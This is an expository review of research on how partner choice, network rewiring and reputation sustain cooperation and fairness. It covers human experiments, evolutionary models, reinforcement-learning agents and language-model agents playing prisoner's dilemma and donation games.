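### Fairness as a product of outside options

Competition to attract partners can explain why people are generous, but it is less clear that it can explain why they are fair. In the example of the buyer and two suppliers, competition gives one side almost everything. In experiments where people divide money, it likewise makes them either too generous or too selfish. Yet people in many societies favour equal shares for equal contributions.

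Baumard and colleagues argue that partner choice can produce fairness when people have equally good alternatives, an idea on which André and Baumard built a formal model in 2011. Suppose two people meet, a deal between them would create a gain of 8, and chance decides who proposes the split. If the other refuses, both can find someone else without losing anything. Whatever split is customary, someone who proposes half the time can expect an average of 4 from her next deal. She should therefore refuse anything less than 4 now, so a proposer who wants the deal has to offer her half. If she had no other partners to turn to, she would do better to accept even a tiny share than to get nothing, which is why Baumard and colleagues think partner control cannot explain fairness.

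That argument relies on people taking turns in the stronger position. *Evolution of equal division among unequal partners* (Debove, Baumard and André, 2015) models a population in which some individuals are stronger than others, and the strong again end up sharing equally with the weak.

People also tend to think that whoever contributes more should get more. Debove, Baumard and André (2017), in *On the evolutionary origins of equity*, simulated 500 individuals. When they cooperated, some produced 1 unit of a resource per unit of time and others produced 2. Whenever two met, one was picked at random to set the division, and the other knew the offer in advance and could turn it down. At the start, nobody shared anything and everybody accepted any offer.

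When new partners were easy to find and partnerships lasted a long time, offers rose until they matched contributions. Low producers gave high producers 66% of what the pair made, high producers gave low producers 33%, and equal producers split evenly. These splits match what each partner could get elsewhere. Two high producers make 4 together and get 2 each, while two low producers make 2 and get 1 each. A mixed pair makes 3, which is just enough to give the high producer 2 and the low producer 1, and neither will accept less.

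When new partners were hard to find and partnerships were short, offers stayed very low, and whoever set the division kept most of the resource, even if they had contributed less. In further simulations, productivity could take any value between 1 and 2, and small neural networks set the offers and the lowest acceptable shares. Individuals again received as much as they had produced. This result is therefore fairly robust within the model, but it depends on new partners being easy to find and on everyone knowing what a partner will offer.

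Baumard and colleagues add a second step to explain why people are fair even when nobody is watching. They imagine two possible partners, Bob and Ann, who have both been reliable so far. Bob respects other people's interests when it benefits him, while Ann does so because she thinks it is right. Ann is less likely to cheat when cheating would benefit her, so a chooser who can tell them apart will prefer her. Since one misjudged attempt to cheat can ruin a reputation, the most efficient way to appear as trustworthy as Ann may be to care, as she does, about doing what is right.

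Baumard and colleagues cite recent hunter-gatherers as evidence that early humans could choose their partners. Among the Hadza of Tanzania, people join and leave camps easily, and when two people have a dispute, one of them often moves away. Among the Chenchu in India, a man with a bad reputation usually has only two or three other groups he could join, and may find that none will keep him. Baumard and colleagues take this as a sign of how strongly the need for partners pushes people to behave well. But having few other groups to join also limits where the victim of an unfair deal can go, and the equal splits in the models depend on victims having somewhere to go.

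### Partners with poor alternatives

In *Biological markets, cooperation, and the evolution of morality*, the philosopher Joeri Witteveen (2019) rejects this explanation of fairness on theoretical, empirical and conceptual grounds. He gives markets a smaller role, in which they helped to preserve norms that had some other origin. He suggests that trade between people who could choose their partners may help to explain why cooperation based on those norms did not break down when humans entered new social and economic environments late in the last ice age.

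One difficulty is that, in these models, people who contribute equally need not receive equal shares. Suppose two people contribute equally to a project that yields 10, but one could earn 4 elsewhere and the other only 1. The first will accept no less than 4 and the second no less than 1, so the first could get anything from 4 to 9. Their alternatives give them no reason to settle on 5 each, and if many others could take the second person's place, she may get little more than 1. Many people would call that exploitation. Resident fish, which wait while a cleaner serves others, are in her position.

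Baumard and colleagues have a partial answer. They stress that if partners have equal opportunities outside the relationship, power within it should make no difference. The 2015 model with strong and weak individuals supports this. But the model does not cover someone who has nowhere else to go, and Baumard and colleagues themselves say that without outside options even very unfair arrangements can be stable.

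Their second step offers more help. Someone like Ann would treat a partner fairly whether or not that partner could leave. But partner choice favours people like Ann only if those who have a choice notice and care how candidates treat those who don't. Something like this may happen on the reef. Bshary and Noë report unpublished observations that cleaners tended to bite their current client less when more clients with a choice of cleaners were nearby. This tendency appeared in 15 of the 16 species compared. When the bystanders were residents, it appeared in only 9 of 14 species, which was not statistically significant.

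## Making and cutting ties in networks

In most of the studies so far, an agent has one partner at a time, so leaving means starting again with a new partner. An agent with several partners can drop one and keep the rest. Researchers model this as a network, in which two agents play each other every round if they have a tie. An agent's neighbours are the agents it has ties with, and rewiring means changing those ties.

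The rules for rewiring vary. In some designs the computer picks a pair of players and one of them says whether the two should have a tie, while in others players choose whom to approach. A new tie may need the consent of both sides or only one, though either side can usually cut a tie alone. Some designs let players rewire after every round, others only once per game.

In many of these games, a player makes one move per round that applies to all her neighbours, so she can't defect against one defector without also defecting against every cooperating neighbour. She can instead cut her tie with the defector, which affects only that neighbour.

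### People who could rewire their ties

Rand, Arbesman and Christakis (2011), in *Dynamic Social Networks Promote Cooperation in Experiments with Humans*, compared four kinds of network. In the first, ties changed at random every round, and in the second they stayed fixed. In the other two, players could change their ties, either rarely or often. Cooperation declined in the first three and stayed high only when players could often change their ties. These players tended to cut ties with defectors and make new ones with cooperators.

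Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013) reanalysed the data and described the set-up in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*. Groups averaged 20 people and began with a fifth of all possible ties. In each round, a player either gave up 50 points per neighbour to give each neighbour 100, or gave nothing. Each round had an 80% chance of being followed by another. After each round, the computer picked 10% of all pairs when rewiring was rare and 30% when it was frequent. One randomly chosen member of each selected pair learned what the other had just done and could make or cut a tie between them without the other's consent.

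A rough calculation suggests why 10% might be too few. Each player belongs to 19 pairs. In each round, about one other person (19 × 0.1 × ½ = 0.95) decides whether to have a tie with her at the lower rate, and nearly three do at the higher rate. If she also cooperates, a tie to a cooperator is worth 50 points a round, or 200 points over the four further rounds she can expect. If all these decisions depended on her last move, cooperating once would gain her at most 190 points at the lower rate and 570 at the higher one. With 3.8 neighbours, the average at the start, she gives up 190 points by cooperating. So at the lower rate she can at best break even, and only if every new tie lasts. The calculation leaves out the risk that current neighbours will retaliate if she defects, which is another reason to cooperate.

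If people cooperate to attract new partners, the behaviour of their current partners should matter less. Jordan and colleagues report that defectors in the frequently rewired networks were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did. Averaged over all rounds, however, defectors in every kind of network were more likely to switch when more of their neighbours cooperated. The reported effect can therefore apply only to part of the game, presumably the early rounds, when players were still making many new ties.

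In *Cooperation and assortativity with dynamic partner updating*, Wang, Suri and Watts (2012) gave players more control. Groups of 24 played 12 rounds, and everyone started with five neighbours. Depending on the game, each player could make up to one, three or five changes after every round, every third round or every sixth. Players chose which ties to cut and whom to approach, but a new tie needed the other player's consent. A rejected proposal still counted as a change. Everyone could see what all the others had done in up to five previous rounds.

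When players could change their ties after every round or every third round, 80% to 100% of them cooperated for most of the game, while cooperation declined in fixed networks. Cooperation collapsed near the end either way. Allowing even one change every three rounds raised cooperation significantly, and further opportunities to change ties added less and less.

People had more opportunities than that in Rand and colleagues' experiment at the 10% rate, where each made about one decision per round, but cooperation still failed. The number of opportunities therefore can't explain the difference. Wang and colleagues attribute it to the freedom to choose which tie to change and the need for consent. Their players also had more information and far more practice, since only 108 people took part in the 94 games, playing about 21 each on average.

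### Why cooperators kept ties with defectors

In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, the assortment came mostly from cooperators avoiding new ties with defectors, and from defectors approaching other defectors more often than they approached cooperators. Only 10% of the changes were cuts, and cooperators still accepted about 40% of the proposals they received from defectors.

The payoffs help to explain this. Wang and colleagues later ran the game with a second set, in which defectors did more damage:

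| Payoff per round from one tie | Original | Modified |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator with a cooperator** | 4 | 4 |
| **Cooperator with a defector** | −1 | −5 |
| **Defector with a cooperator** | 7 | 7 |
| **Defector with a defector** | 1 | −1 |
| **No tie** | 0 | 0 |

With the original payoffs, a cooperator who can make one change gains 4 by adding a cooperator but only 1 by dropping a defector. With the modified payoffs, dropping a defector gains 5. Two defectors also have a reason to cut their tie, because it now loses them money.

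The share of changes that were cuts rose to 22%, and cooperation also rose, even though cooperating had become riskier. In seven of nine games with rewiring, more than 90% of players cooperated in nine of the twelve rounds. Under both sets of payoffs, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and defecting is the better move when ties are fixed. When players can cut ties, it also matters whether a bad tie is worse than none. In the modified game, the payoff for having no tie is 0, which is between the payoffs for mutual cooperation and mutual defection, as in the optional prisoner's dilemma.

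Having too few changes to spare can't be the whole explanation, though. In some of the original games, nearly everyone was tied to everyone else by the fourth round, so players had almost nobody left to add and could use their changes to cut ties. When a few defectors appeared, cooperators still tended to start defecting instead of cutting ties with them, and defection spread.

### How fast ties change

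As in the network of Leung and colleagues, cooperation in an earlier model depends on how quickly agents change their ties compared with how quickly they change their behaviour. Santos, Pacheco and Lenaerts (2006), in *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties*, simulated 1,000 agents with about 30 ties each. Every agent either cooperates with all its neighbours or defects against all of them, and behaviour that earns more tends to spread.

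Suppose a cooperator, A, has a tie to a defector, B. A wants to move the tie elsewhere and B wants to keep it. A gets its way with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(Π_A − Π_B))),

where Π is an agent's total earnings from all its ties and β is 0.005. With such a small β, the outcome is close to a coin toss. Even if A earns 30 points less than B, it succeeds about 46% of the time. The tie then moves to a random neighbour of B. This is a sensible place to look, because B also tries to keep ties with cooperators. If both agents defect, both want to move the tie, and the same formula decides which of them keeps its end.

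The ratio W measures how fast ties adjust compared with moves. With T = 2, R = 1, P = 0 and S = −1, cooperators died out when W was low and took over once it passed about 4. The critical value was higher when agents had more ties, because they had more bad ones to replace. The benefit of cooperation here was only twice its cost, but by an earlier rule of thumb for fixed networks with 30 ties per agent, it must exceed 30 times the cost for a lone cooperator to have a good chance of spreading. Near the critical value, the few surviving cooperators gained a very large number of ties, because everyone who left a defector was looking for a cooperator.

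Experiments with people give conflicting evidence about such a threshold. Rand and colleagues' results are consistent with one between 10% and 30%, but Wang and colleagues found gradual improvement starting from low rates. People can anticipate that others will avoid them if they defect, whereas agents in the model change their moves only in response to earnings. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, players already cooperated more in the opening rounds when they knew they could rewire frequently, which suggests that they anticipated being avoided if they defected.

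Cooperation can decline when people have too many chances to change ties, as well as too few. *Quality versus quantity of social ties in experimental cooperative networks* (Shirado, Fu and colleagues, 2013) tested nine rewiring rates with 1,529 people in 90 networks. The payoffs and rewiring rules matched those of Rand and colleagues, but each game lasted 15 rounds, and nobody took part twice. About 65% of people cooperated at the start. Cooperation held up best when the computer offered 70% of pairs for rewiring in each round, and declined at 0%, 30% and 100%. The decline at 30% conflicts with the stable cooperation that Rand and colleagues found at that rate, so the best rate probably depends on other details, such as how long the game lasts.

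At low rewiring rates, people wanted more ties and accepted defectors to get them. At very high rates, cooperators cut their ties with defectors, but the defectors kept making new ones, which didn't need the cooperators' consent, and some cooperators gave up and defected too. Suppose that whenever the computer asks, cooperators cut ties to defectors and defectors make ties to cooperators. The computer asks each side equally often, so in the long run the defector made the latest decision in half of these pairs, and that half have a tie. The rewiring rate changes only how soon the network reaches that point. If new ties needed consent, cooperators could refuse and these ties would disappear.

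Shirado and colleagues acknowledge that requiring consent could have changed their results. Wang and colleagues' modified game did require consent, and cooperation in it was about as high when players could change all 23 of their possible ties after every round as when they could change five.

Software can also help people choose partners. In *Network Engineering Using Autonomous Agents Increases Cooperation in Human Groups*, Shirado and Christakis (2020) added simple bots to some of 64 networks, which included 1,024 people in total. The bots had only local information. When they intervened in people's choice of partners, cooperation rose from 60.4% to 79.4% by the end. This was a better result than the other uses of bots in the experiment.

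### Learning agents that pick a partner

Anastassacos, Hailes and Musolesi (2019) published the first influential result of this kind for reinforcement learning, in *Partner Selection for the Emergence of Cooperation in Multi-Agent Systems*. They trained 20 agents on a prisoner's dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. In each round, every agent saw every other agent's last move and picked one of them to play. The chosen agent could not refuse, and any number of others could pick it too. The two then saw each other's last move, which might have been against a different agent, and each cooperated or defected.

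Each agent used two small neural networks, one to pick a partner and one to play. Both used Q-learning, with the payoff from the game as the only reward. An agent's rule for playing could depend only on its partner's last move, which left four possibilities: always cooperate, always defect, copy that move (tit-for-tat) or play the opposite move.

| Training episodes | What happened |
|---|---|
| **0–2,500** | Agents learned to defect, and had not yet learned whom to pick |
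| **2,500–5,000** | Agents picked partners who had just cooperated, mostly to exploit them |
| **5,000–10,000** | Tit-for-tat spread and exploitation fell; mutual cooperation rose steadily from about 7,500 |
| **10,000–15,000** | Mutual cooperation overtook exploitation; about 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their last game |
| **After 15,000** | Most games ended in mutual cooperation |

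Better selection therefore helped exploiters first. It also gave cooperators more games, including some with agents who happened to cooperate while exploring. Once there were enough cooperators, agents could learn that it was worthwhile to defect against a partner who had just defected, while cooperating kept them attractive to others.

This transition was easier because the lowest payoff was 0. An agent that exploiters picked repeatedly gained nothing from those games, but it lost nothing either. In the donation game, it would lose c each time, and because it could not refuse, being picked often could hurt it. A right to refuse might then be essential, though Anastassacos and colleagues did not test this.

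In Anastassacos and colleagues' set-up, agents cooperated more when they chose their partners than when they met random partners or always played the same one. Agents that met random partners quickly learned to defect and never recovered. Two agents that always played each other also learned to defect every time. The learning experiments on leaving had no such fixed pairs.

Cooperation also depended on how often agents tried random moves. Agents that tried them often went through the phases faster but cooperated less at the end. With too few random moves, agents did not reach cooperation even when given twice as many episodes.

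Tit-for-tat became the most common rule even though agents that always cooperated earned more during the transition. When a tit-for-tat agent punishes a defector by defecting, others see that its last move was a defection and are less likely to choose it next. Agents that always cooperate avoid this loss and still benefit from the punishment, but if every agent did this, defecting would be advantageous again.

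### Choosing partners and punishing them

*Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation* (Dasgupta and Musolesi, 2023) combined partner selection with punishment. Groups of five agents trained for 2,000 episodes. At the start of each episode, an agent either picked a partner by reputation or got a random one, and the pair stayed together for ten rounds. After each round, agents could reduce the payoff of their own partner (direct punishment), of an agent in another pair (third-party punishment), or both. An agent's reputation rose when it cooperated or punished a defector, and fell when it defected or punished a cooperator.

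In Dasgupta and Musolesi's initial setup, an agent that punished a defector lost 3 points overall. They expected that agents might punish anyway, since a better reputation would attract partners. But the agents did not learn to punish, and cooperation failed in every version, including those with partner selection. When the researchers raised the reward for punishing a defector so that the punisher gained 2 points overall, cooperation succeeded in every version.

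With this subsidy, partner selection made only a modest difference. It raised cooperation among agents that could punish their own partners and smoothed out cycles of defection and punishment. Combining selection with this type of punishment also gave the group its highest total reward. Among agents that could punish members of other pairs, selection slightly delayed cooperation, perhaps because they had more to learn.

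These results do not show that punishment works better than partner choice, because the main comparison has no group that could choose partners but not punish. The closest is the unsubsidised version with partner selection, in which agents hardly learned to punish and cooperation failed. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents learned to cooperate without any separate punishment, but they came from a population four times as large, picked a new partner every round and trained for much longer. They too were still mostly defecting after 2,000 episodes, although episodes in the two experiments are not the same length.

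### Language models with fixed neighbours

People often cooperate more when they keep the same neighbours than when partners mix freely. In *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents*, Han, Battu and colleagues (2025) found that language models instead cooperated more when partners mixed. The models also adjusted little to the shape of the network and differed considerably from one another.

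*Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues, 2026) repeats a large experiment, first run on people, with nine open-weight models. One network was a grid of 625 agents with four neighbours each, and the other had 604 agents with 2 to 16 neighbours each. For each neighbour who cooperated, an agent got 7 if it cooperated too and 10 if it defected. It got nothing from neighbours who defected. In a control version, the computer reshuffled each agent's neighbours every round but kept their number the same.

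Average cooperation among the nine models varied widely, and Qwen3 32B cooperated most. The researchers ran the full comparison with a Llama 4 model, which was closest to people on the fixed grid:

| Share of cooperative moves | People | Llama 4 |
|---|---|---|
| **Grid, fixed neighbours** | 37% | 29% |
| **Grid, reshuffled** | 29% | 24% |
| **Uneven network, fixed neighbours** | 41% | 31% |
| **Uneven network, reshuffled** | 32% | 36% |

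Keeping the same neighbours raised cooperation among people by about 8 percentage points on both networks. For Llama 4, it raised cooperation by 5 points on the grid and lowered it by 5 on the uneven network. Han and colleagues' finding holds in one of these two cases. Since the researchers picked this model for its resemblance to people on the fixed grid, the figures for the other networks are a better test of whether it behaves like people.

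The Llama 4 agents also varied less than people did. On the fixed grid, individual cooperation rates had a standard deviation of 7 percentage points among the agents and 17 among people. Qwen3 32B showed a similar lack of variety. In the model of McNamara and colleagues, being choosy is worthwhile only if potential partners differ. If many copies of one language model behave almost identically, letting them choose among themselves may change little. A mixture of models would give agents a more varied choice of partners.

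### Language models that can rewire

*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* used such a mixture as well as groups with a single model. Eight agents each started with $1.00 and played 16 rounds. As in Rand and colleagues' experiment, cooperating cost a fixed amount per neighbour, here $0.05, and gave each neighbour twice as much. An agent that could not afford to cooperate had to defect. After each round, the program picked another agent for an agent to consider. If the two were already neighbours, the agent choosing could keep or remove the tie. Otherwise, it could add a tie or skip. The agent choosing knew what the other had done in the previous round. The rules mention no way for the other agent to refuse a new tie.

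*Social Behavior Among Autonomous AI* tested four small models and three starting networks. One was tightly clustered, one had a few agents with many ties, and one had ties placed at random. When all eight agents used the same model, they cooperated at these rates:

| Model | Clustered | A few hubs | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Mistral** | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| **Llama 3** | 100% | 100% | 86% |
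| **Gemma 3** | 19% | 47% | 76% |
| **Phi-3** | 32% | 40% | 43% |

Groups of Mistral or Llama 3 agents tended to add ties, while groups of Gemma 3 agents lost them. In mixed groups, with two agents per model, Mistral cooperated at least 94% of the time and Phi-3 at most 37%. Gemma 3 cooperated somewhat more than it did in Gemma-only groups, rising from 19% to 44% on the clustered network. Being grouped with more cooperative models may have helped, but with only eight agents and no mixed group with fixed ties for comparison, it's hard to tell whether rewiring played any part.

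The researchers attribute three models' higher cooperation on the random network to its structure. But the networks also differed in how many ties they had. In the mixed groups, agents began with an average of 6.25 neighbours out of a possible 7 on the clustered network, and 2.5 on the random one. Cooperating with all of them therefore cost about $0.31 a round on the clustered network and $0.13 on the random one. If all its neighbours defected, an average agent could afford to cooperate for three rounds on the clustered network and eight on the random one. Some of the recorded defections may have come from agents that had run out of money.

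Instructions also affected cooperation. Agents cooperated 65% of the time with a neutral prompt, 89% when told to maximise their own wealth, and 93% when told to maximise society's. The self-interested prompt raised cooperation, perhaps because it led agents to think about later rounds or about keeping their partners. Repeating the experiment with fixed ties would help separate these explanations, because only the second depends on rewiring.

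### Popularity, similarity and tone

Language models also choose partners for reasons unrelated to past cooperation. Papachristou and Yuan (2025) asked language-model agents to pick partners. According to the summary of their results in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*, agents with many ties attracted more, two agents with a partner in common tended to connect, and similar agents preferred one another, all of which are familiar patterns in human networks.

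Each of these habits could weaken the link between cooperating and being chosen. In the model of Santos and colleagues, agents gain many ties because they cooperate. If agents instead choose partners who are already popular, a defector that becomes popular early could keep attracting partners. Simulations suggest that a preference for partners' partners makes it harder for cooperation to spread beyond a local group. Similarity helps cooperators find each other only if the traits agents compare are related to cooperation.

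The way agents are allowed to choose partners affects which of these habits appear. Papachristou and Yuan's agents, like those in most such studies, chose from a list of candidates. The fifty agents in *Reproducible Social Structure* could contact anyone and had to keep communicating to maintain a relationship. They showed no preference for partners from their own region, and similarity in personality was a poor predictor of which pairs would last.

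The tone of their first conversations predicted more. Most pairs soon stopped talking, and at each hourly step only about 4% of the conversations that had begun turned into lasting relationships. Pairs that expressed similar and unusually strong emotions in their first two hours of contact were 1.24 times as likely as average to form a lasting relationship, and those that expressed similar and unusually strong personality traits were 1.30 times as likely. The pattern did not appear when the agents used Llama 4 Scout, so it may be specific to certain models. Where it holds, a defector might be able to keep a partner by matching its tone, at least until the partner noticed the losses.

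Choosing partners by popularity can also put weaker agents in charge of a task. In 2026 experiments with 100 language-model agents that chose their own collaborators, agents that were already prominent attracted more connections. Those running on smaller or older models sometimes became more central than stronger ones, depending on the model family, the instructions and the task. Strengthening the tendency to connect with prominent agents improved the group's performance when stronger agents were at the centre, but weakening it worked better when weaker agents were there.

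## What choosers know about possible partners

An agent that wants a cooperative partner has to find out which candidates cooperate. If it knows nothing about them, choosing among four candidates is no better than picking one at random.

Suppose ten cooperators and ten cheats meet in pairs, one pair at a time, and cooperators refuse anyone they know to have cheated. What they know then limits how often cheating can succeed:

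| What a cooperator knows | Most times the ten cheats can succeed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **No history** | No limit | Choice is guesswork |
| **Own experience** | 100 (each cheat exploits each cooperator once) | Each victim has to learn the hard way |
| **Public record** | 10 (each cheat succeeds once) | A cheat may return under a new name |
| **Hearsay** | Between 10 and 100, if reports are true | Reports may be false, or never arrive |

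Agents' own experience protects them less in a larger population. With a thousand cooperators, the ten cheats could each exploit every cooperator once, or 10,000 times in all, but a public record would still stop them after ten successes. Anastassacos and colleagues' agents each saw everyone's last move, which served as a short public record. Russell and colleagues' agents knew nothing about newcomers and learned to defect against them.

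### Helping helpers and choosing helpers

In *The benefits of being seen to help others*, Roberts, Raihani and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways a good record can benefit its owner. In indirect reciprocity, people help those who have helped others. In reputation-based partner choice, they choose partners who have helped others.

Suppose Dana pays 1 to give Eli 2, and Farah sees it. Under indirect reciprocity, Farah later pays 1 to give Dana 2. Dana is now 1 ahead, but Farah is 1 behind until somebody rewards her. Under partner choice, Farah instead picks Dana as her partner for ten rounds of the donation game. If both cooperate throughout, each earns 10 from the partnership, so Dana is 9 ahead after subtracting the 1 she paid to help Eli. Farah gives up nothing by picking Dana, and would have earned less with a defector.

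The two theories therefore make different predictions, several of which Roberts and colleagues set out:

| | Indirect reciprocity | Reputation-based partner choice |
|---|---|---|
| **Does it cost anything to reward a helper?** | Yes | No |
| **What does the reward depend on?** | What the helper has done | What the helper is likely to be worth as a partner |
| **Must the original help benefit someone?** | Yes | No, if it shows something about the helper |
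| **Do people compete to help more and more?** | No | Yes |

Gifts to charity fit partner choice better than indirect reciprocity, because a donor can't make them depend on whether the recipient has helped others. The competitive generosity that experimenters see when people can choose partners also fits partner choice better. In a 2013 experiment that Roberts and colleagues cite, the prospect of being chosen led people to invest more in their reputations than indirect reciprocity did. But some people hide their good deeds, perhaps because obvious generosity looks calculated. Several of these researchers helped develop partner-choice theory. Milinski (2016), in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, instead defends indirect reciprocity and compares a good reputation to money that a person can spend when in need of help.

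Indirect reciprocity has a well-known weakness. Under image scoring, the simplest way to keep a record, an individual's score rises when she helps and falls when she doesn't, so refusing to help a defector damages her own score. She can protect it by helping everybody, but then defectors prosper. Under a more complex rule, called standing, a refusal is excused if the other individual had defected. That requires people to know why someone refused, and experiments have given conflicting results on whether people take this into account.

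Letting donors choose whom to help avoids the problem. In *Partner Choice Drives the Evolution of Cooperation via Indirect Reciprocity*, Roberts (2015) simulated 10,000 individuals in groups of 100. Helping lowered the donor's payoff by 1 and raised the recipient's by 2. In one version the program assigned recipients at random, and in another donors could search their group for someone who had helped at the last opportunity.

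| Cooperation rate | Random recipient | Chosen recipient |
|---|---|---|
| **Image scoring** | 52% | 96% |
| **Standing** | 85% | 96% |

Donors could use the same scores in both columns. When the program assigned recipients, those who received help had an average score of −0.13 on a scale from −1 to 1, so donors barely favoured cooperators. When donors chose their own recipients, the average was 0.92. A donor who can find a cooperator never has to refuse a defector, so it no longer matters whether the record explains refusals.

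Choice helped less in small groups, and cooperation fell to 71% in groups of four. Cooperation also fell, to 88%, when choosiness was itself a trait that could spread or die out, and only about half the individuals ended up choosy. The model assumes that every score is accurate. It still models indirect reciprocity, because donors choose who receives a gift rather than a partner for a lasting relationship.

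### Reputation among language-model agents

In Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025), *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs*, language-model agents build a record themselves. The system, RepuNet, has 20 agents. Prompts describe ten of them as self-interested, and often willing to gain at others' expense, and the other ten as altruistic. Ren and colleagues ran it in three scenarios:

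- In the prisoner's dilemma, pairs of agents play for payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.
- In voluntary participation, agents decide whether to join a programme that saves energy for the community but is inconvenient for them. They can change their minds after every five rounds of conversation.
- In the investment game, a trustee proposes how to divide the proceeds of an investment. If the investor agrees and pays in, the money doubles, and the trustee can then keep to the agreement or break it.

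After each encounter, an agent writes a short description of its partner and gives it a score from −1 to 1, taking its earlier opinion into account. It also describes and scores itself, based on how it thinks others see it. It then decides whether to gossip about the partner, and to whom. The listener judges how credible the report is from the gossiper's reputation and from how much past gossip it found unconvincing, and may revise its opinion.

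The agents start without any ties. After an encounter, each agent decides whether it wants a tie to the other for future rounds, so a tie can be one-sided. Gossip can lead an agent to drop a tie, but not to form one with another agent it has never met. The language model makes all these decisions without a formula for scores or ties.

Ren and colleagues then removed parts of the system. The table gives average cooperation over the last five rounds of five runs, with the reported spread in brackets:

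| | Prisoner's dilemma | Voluntary participation | Investment game |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full system** | 0.93 (±0.04) | 0.85 (±0.03) | 0.98 (±0.02) |
| **No gossip** | 0.90 (±0.04) | 0.81 (±0.04) | 0.96 (±0.01) |
| **No reputation** | 0.46 (±0.21) | 0.29 (±0.07) | 0.26 (±0.34) |
| **Neither** | 0.09 (±0.07) | 0.19 (±0.06) | 0.17 (±0.08) |

The paper's text reports cooperation below 20% both without reputation and without the whole system, but the table shows this only in its bottom row. Gossip without reputations seems to help in the prisoner's dilemma, though results varied widely between runs. Once agents form reputations from their own encounters, gossip adds little.

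The prompts alone don't explain these rates. If all 20 agents made the same number of moves in the prisoner's dilemma, a rate of 0.93 means the self-interested agents cooperated at least 86% of the time, and a rate of 0.09 means even the altruistic ones cooperated at most 18% of the time. The pattern held for two other models. Without the full system, Qwen3 plus cooperated 10% of the time in the prisoner's dilemma and Gemini 2.5 Flash 25%. With it, both cooperated 95% of the time. The main experiments used GPT-4o mini, and all three models are now old.

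How much the choice of partners contributed is less clear. In the published snapshots, which come from one run per scenario, agents with good reputations form clusters and those with bad ones become isolated. But none of the four conditions removes only the ability to cut ties. Agents without reputations still had a changing network, and agents with reputations could always use them both to choose partners and to decide how to treat those partners. Writing down how others see it may also make an agent more cooperative with any partner. To isolate the effect of partner choice, an experimenter would have to keep the reputations but assign the partners.

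### When the record is hearsay

A program that classifies the tone of text rated about 90% of the gossip in RepuNet's voluntary-participation scenario as positive. The agents that others discussed most also had the best reputations. Ren and colleagues conclude that language-model agents, unlike people, prefer to share good news. But 85% of agents in this scenario were taking part by the end, so there was also more good behaviour than bad to report. If agents do hold back criticism, a listener would have to treat silence about a candidate as a warning, even though it could equally mean that nobody has met the candidate.

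Negative gossip plays a larger role in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), where the agents are all self-interested and gossip in public. Persistent defectors got a bad reputation, and the others gradually excluded them. Agents could compare several reports and check them against their own experience, which protected the group even against gossipers who colluded. The paper reports that a simple good-or-bad signal worked less well than gossip, because agents also learn from open-ended messages what behaviour is acceptable. In *CoopEval*, however, more detailed records slightly reduced cooperation.

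A high cooperation rate doesn't show that the record is honest. *Cooperation on dynamic networks within an uncertain reputation environment* describes experiments in which people could fake their reputations. Cooperation survived, but dishonest participants deceived the honest ones, who lost out. Simulations based on these experiments gave similar results with larger populations and longer games. An average over everyone's moves would not reveal the harm to honest players.

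The outcome also depends on how the record-keeper judges each action. The image scoring rule treats refusing a defector as bad, but the standing rule does not. Language models could increasingly make such judgements. In *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation*, Pires, Samson and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models judge more than 40,000 invented decisions in social dilemmas. They then used an evolutionary model to study how cooperative a population would become if it adopted each language model's standards.

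Agents built on different models may also respond differently to the same opportunity to earn a good reputation. In earlier donation games, cooperation evolved among Claude agents but not among Gemini or GPT-4o agents. In *Strategy Evolution in Repeated Donation Games among Large Language Model*, Horibe and Toyokawa study the process behind such differences, including the variety of strategies that agents adopt.

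### Starting again under a new name

Even an accurate public record is little use to choosers if a cheat can discard it. Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, give the example of a woman who invented an eating disorder and an abusive boyfriend to win sympathy in an online support group. When the group found her out, she took a new story to a second group, and then moved on to a third. In a group for parents of premature babies, a similar deception led members to check newcomers' stories, and their suspicion put off some genuine parents.

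Their model uses the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1. Players meet at random and can see everything anyone has done under their current name. After each round, a fraction α of the players leave for good and the same number of newcomers arrive, so a player stays for 1/α rounds on average.

If names are permanent, everyone can cooperate with newcomers, because a player who cheats earns an extra 1 but faces punishment in the next round. If players can change names freely, a cheater takes a new name and others cooperate with them as they would with a real newcomer.

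Friedman and Resnick's remedy is to put newcomers at a disadvantage. When a newcomer meets an established player, the newcomer cooperates, while the established player defects with probability q. Two newcomers cooperate with each other, as do two established players.

To find how large q must be, compare the next round for someone who keeps her name and someone who has just changed it. The one with a new name meets an established player with probability 1 − α, and then loses 2 with probability q, because she gets −1 instead of 1. The one who kept her name meets a newcomer with probability α, and then gains an extra 1 with probability q. In a large population, the difference is q[2(1 − α) + α], or q(2 − α). Cheating gains 1 immediately, and the cheat reaches the next round with probability 1 − α, so cheating doesn't pay if

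(1 − α)(2 − α)q ≥ 1.

Each time an established player exploits a newcomer, the pair earns 1 in total instead of 2. At the smallest sufficient q, this reduces the average payoff per player from 1 to

1 − α/(2 − α).

| Average stay | Share replaced each round (α) | Chance that an established player exploits a newcomer (q) | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50 rounds** | 0.02 | 52% | 0.99 |
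| **10 rounds** | 0.10 | 58% | 0.95 |
| **5 rounds** | 0.20 | 69% | 0.89 |

The trust-building phase has the same purpose, but both partners go without cooperation during it. Here the established player receives half of what the newcomer gives up, so the deterrent is less wasteful. Real markets have similar customs. eBay sellers might wait for a newcomer's cheque to clear before posting the goods, and among traders of *Magic* playing cards, the person without a reputation had to send the first card.

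Friedman and Resnick prove that, with many players and occasional mistakes, no equilibrium does significantly better than dues, under which players punish newcomers who have done nothing wrong. This seems unfair, and in theory players could punish newcomers only after somebody has cheated. But in a large population somebody defects by mistake in almost every round, so that rule would rarely spare newcomers. The proof covers populations in which fewer than 30% of players leave each round.

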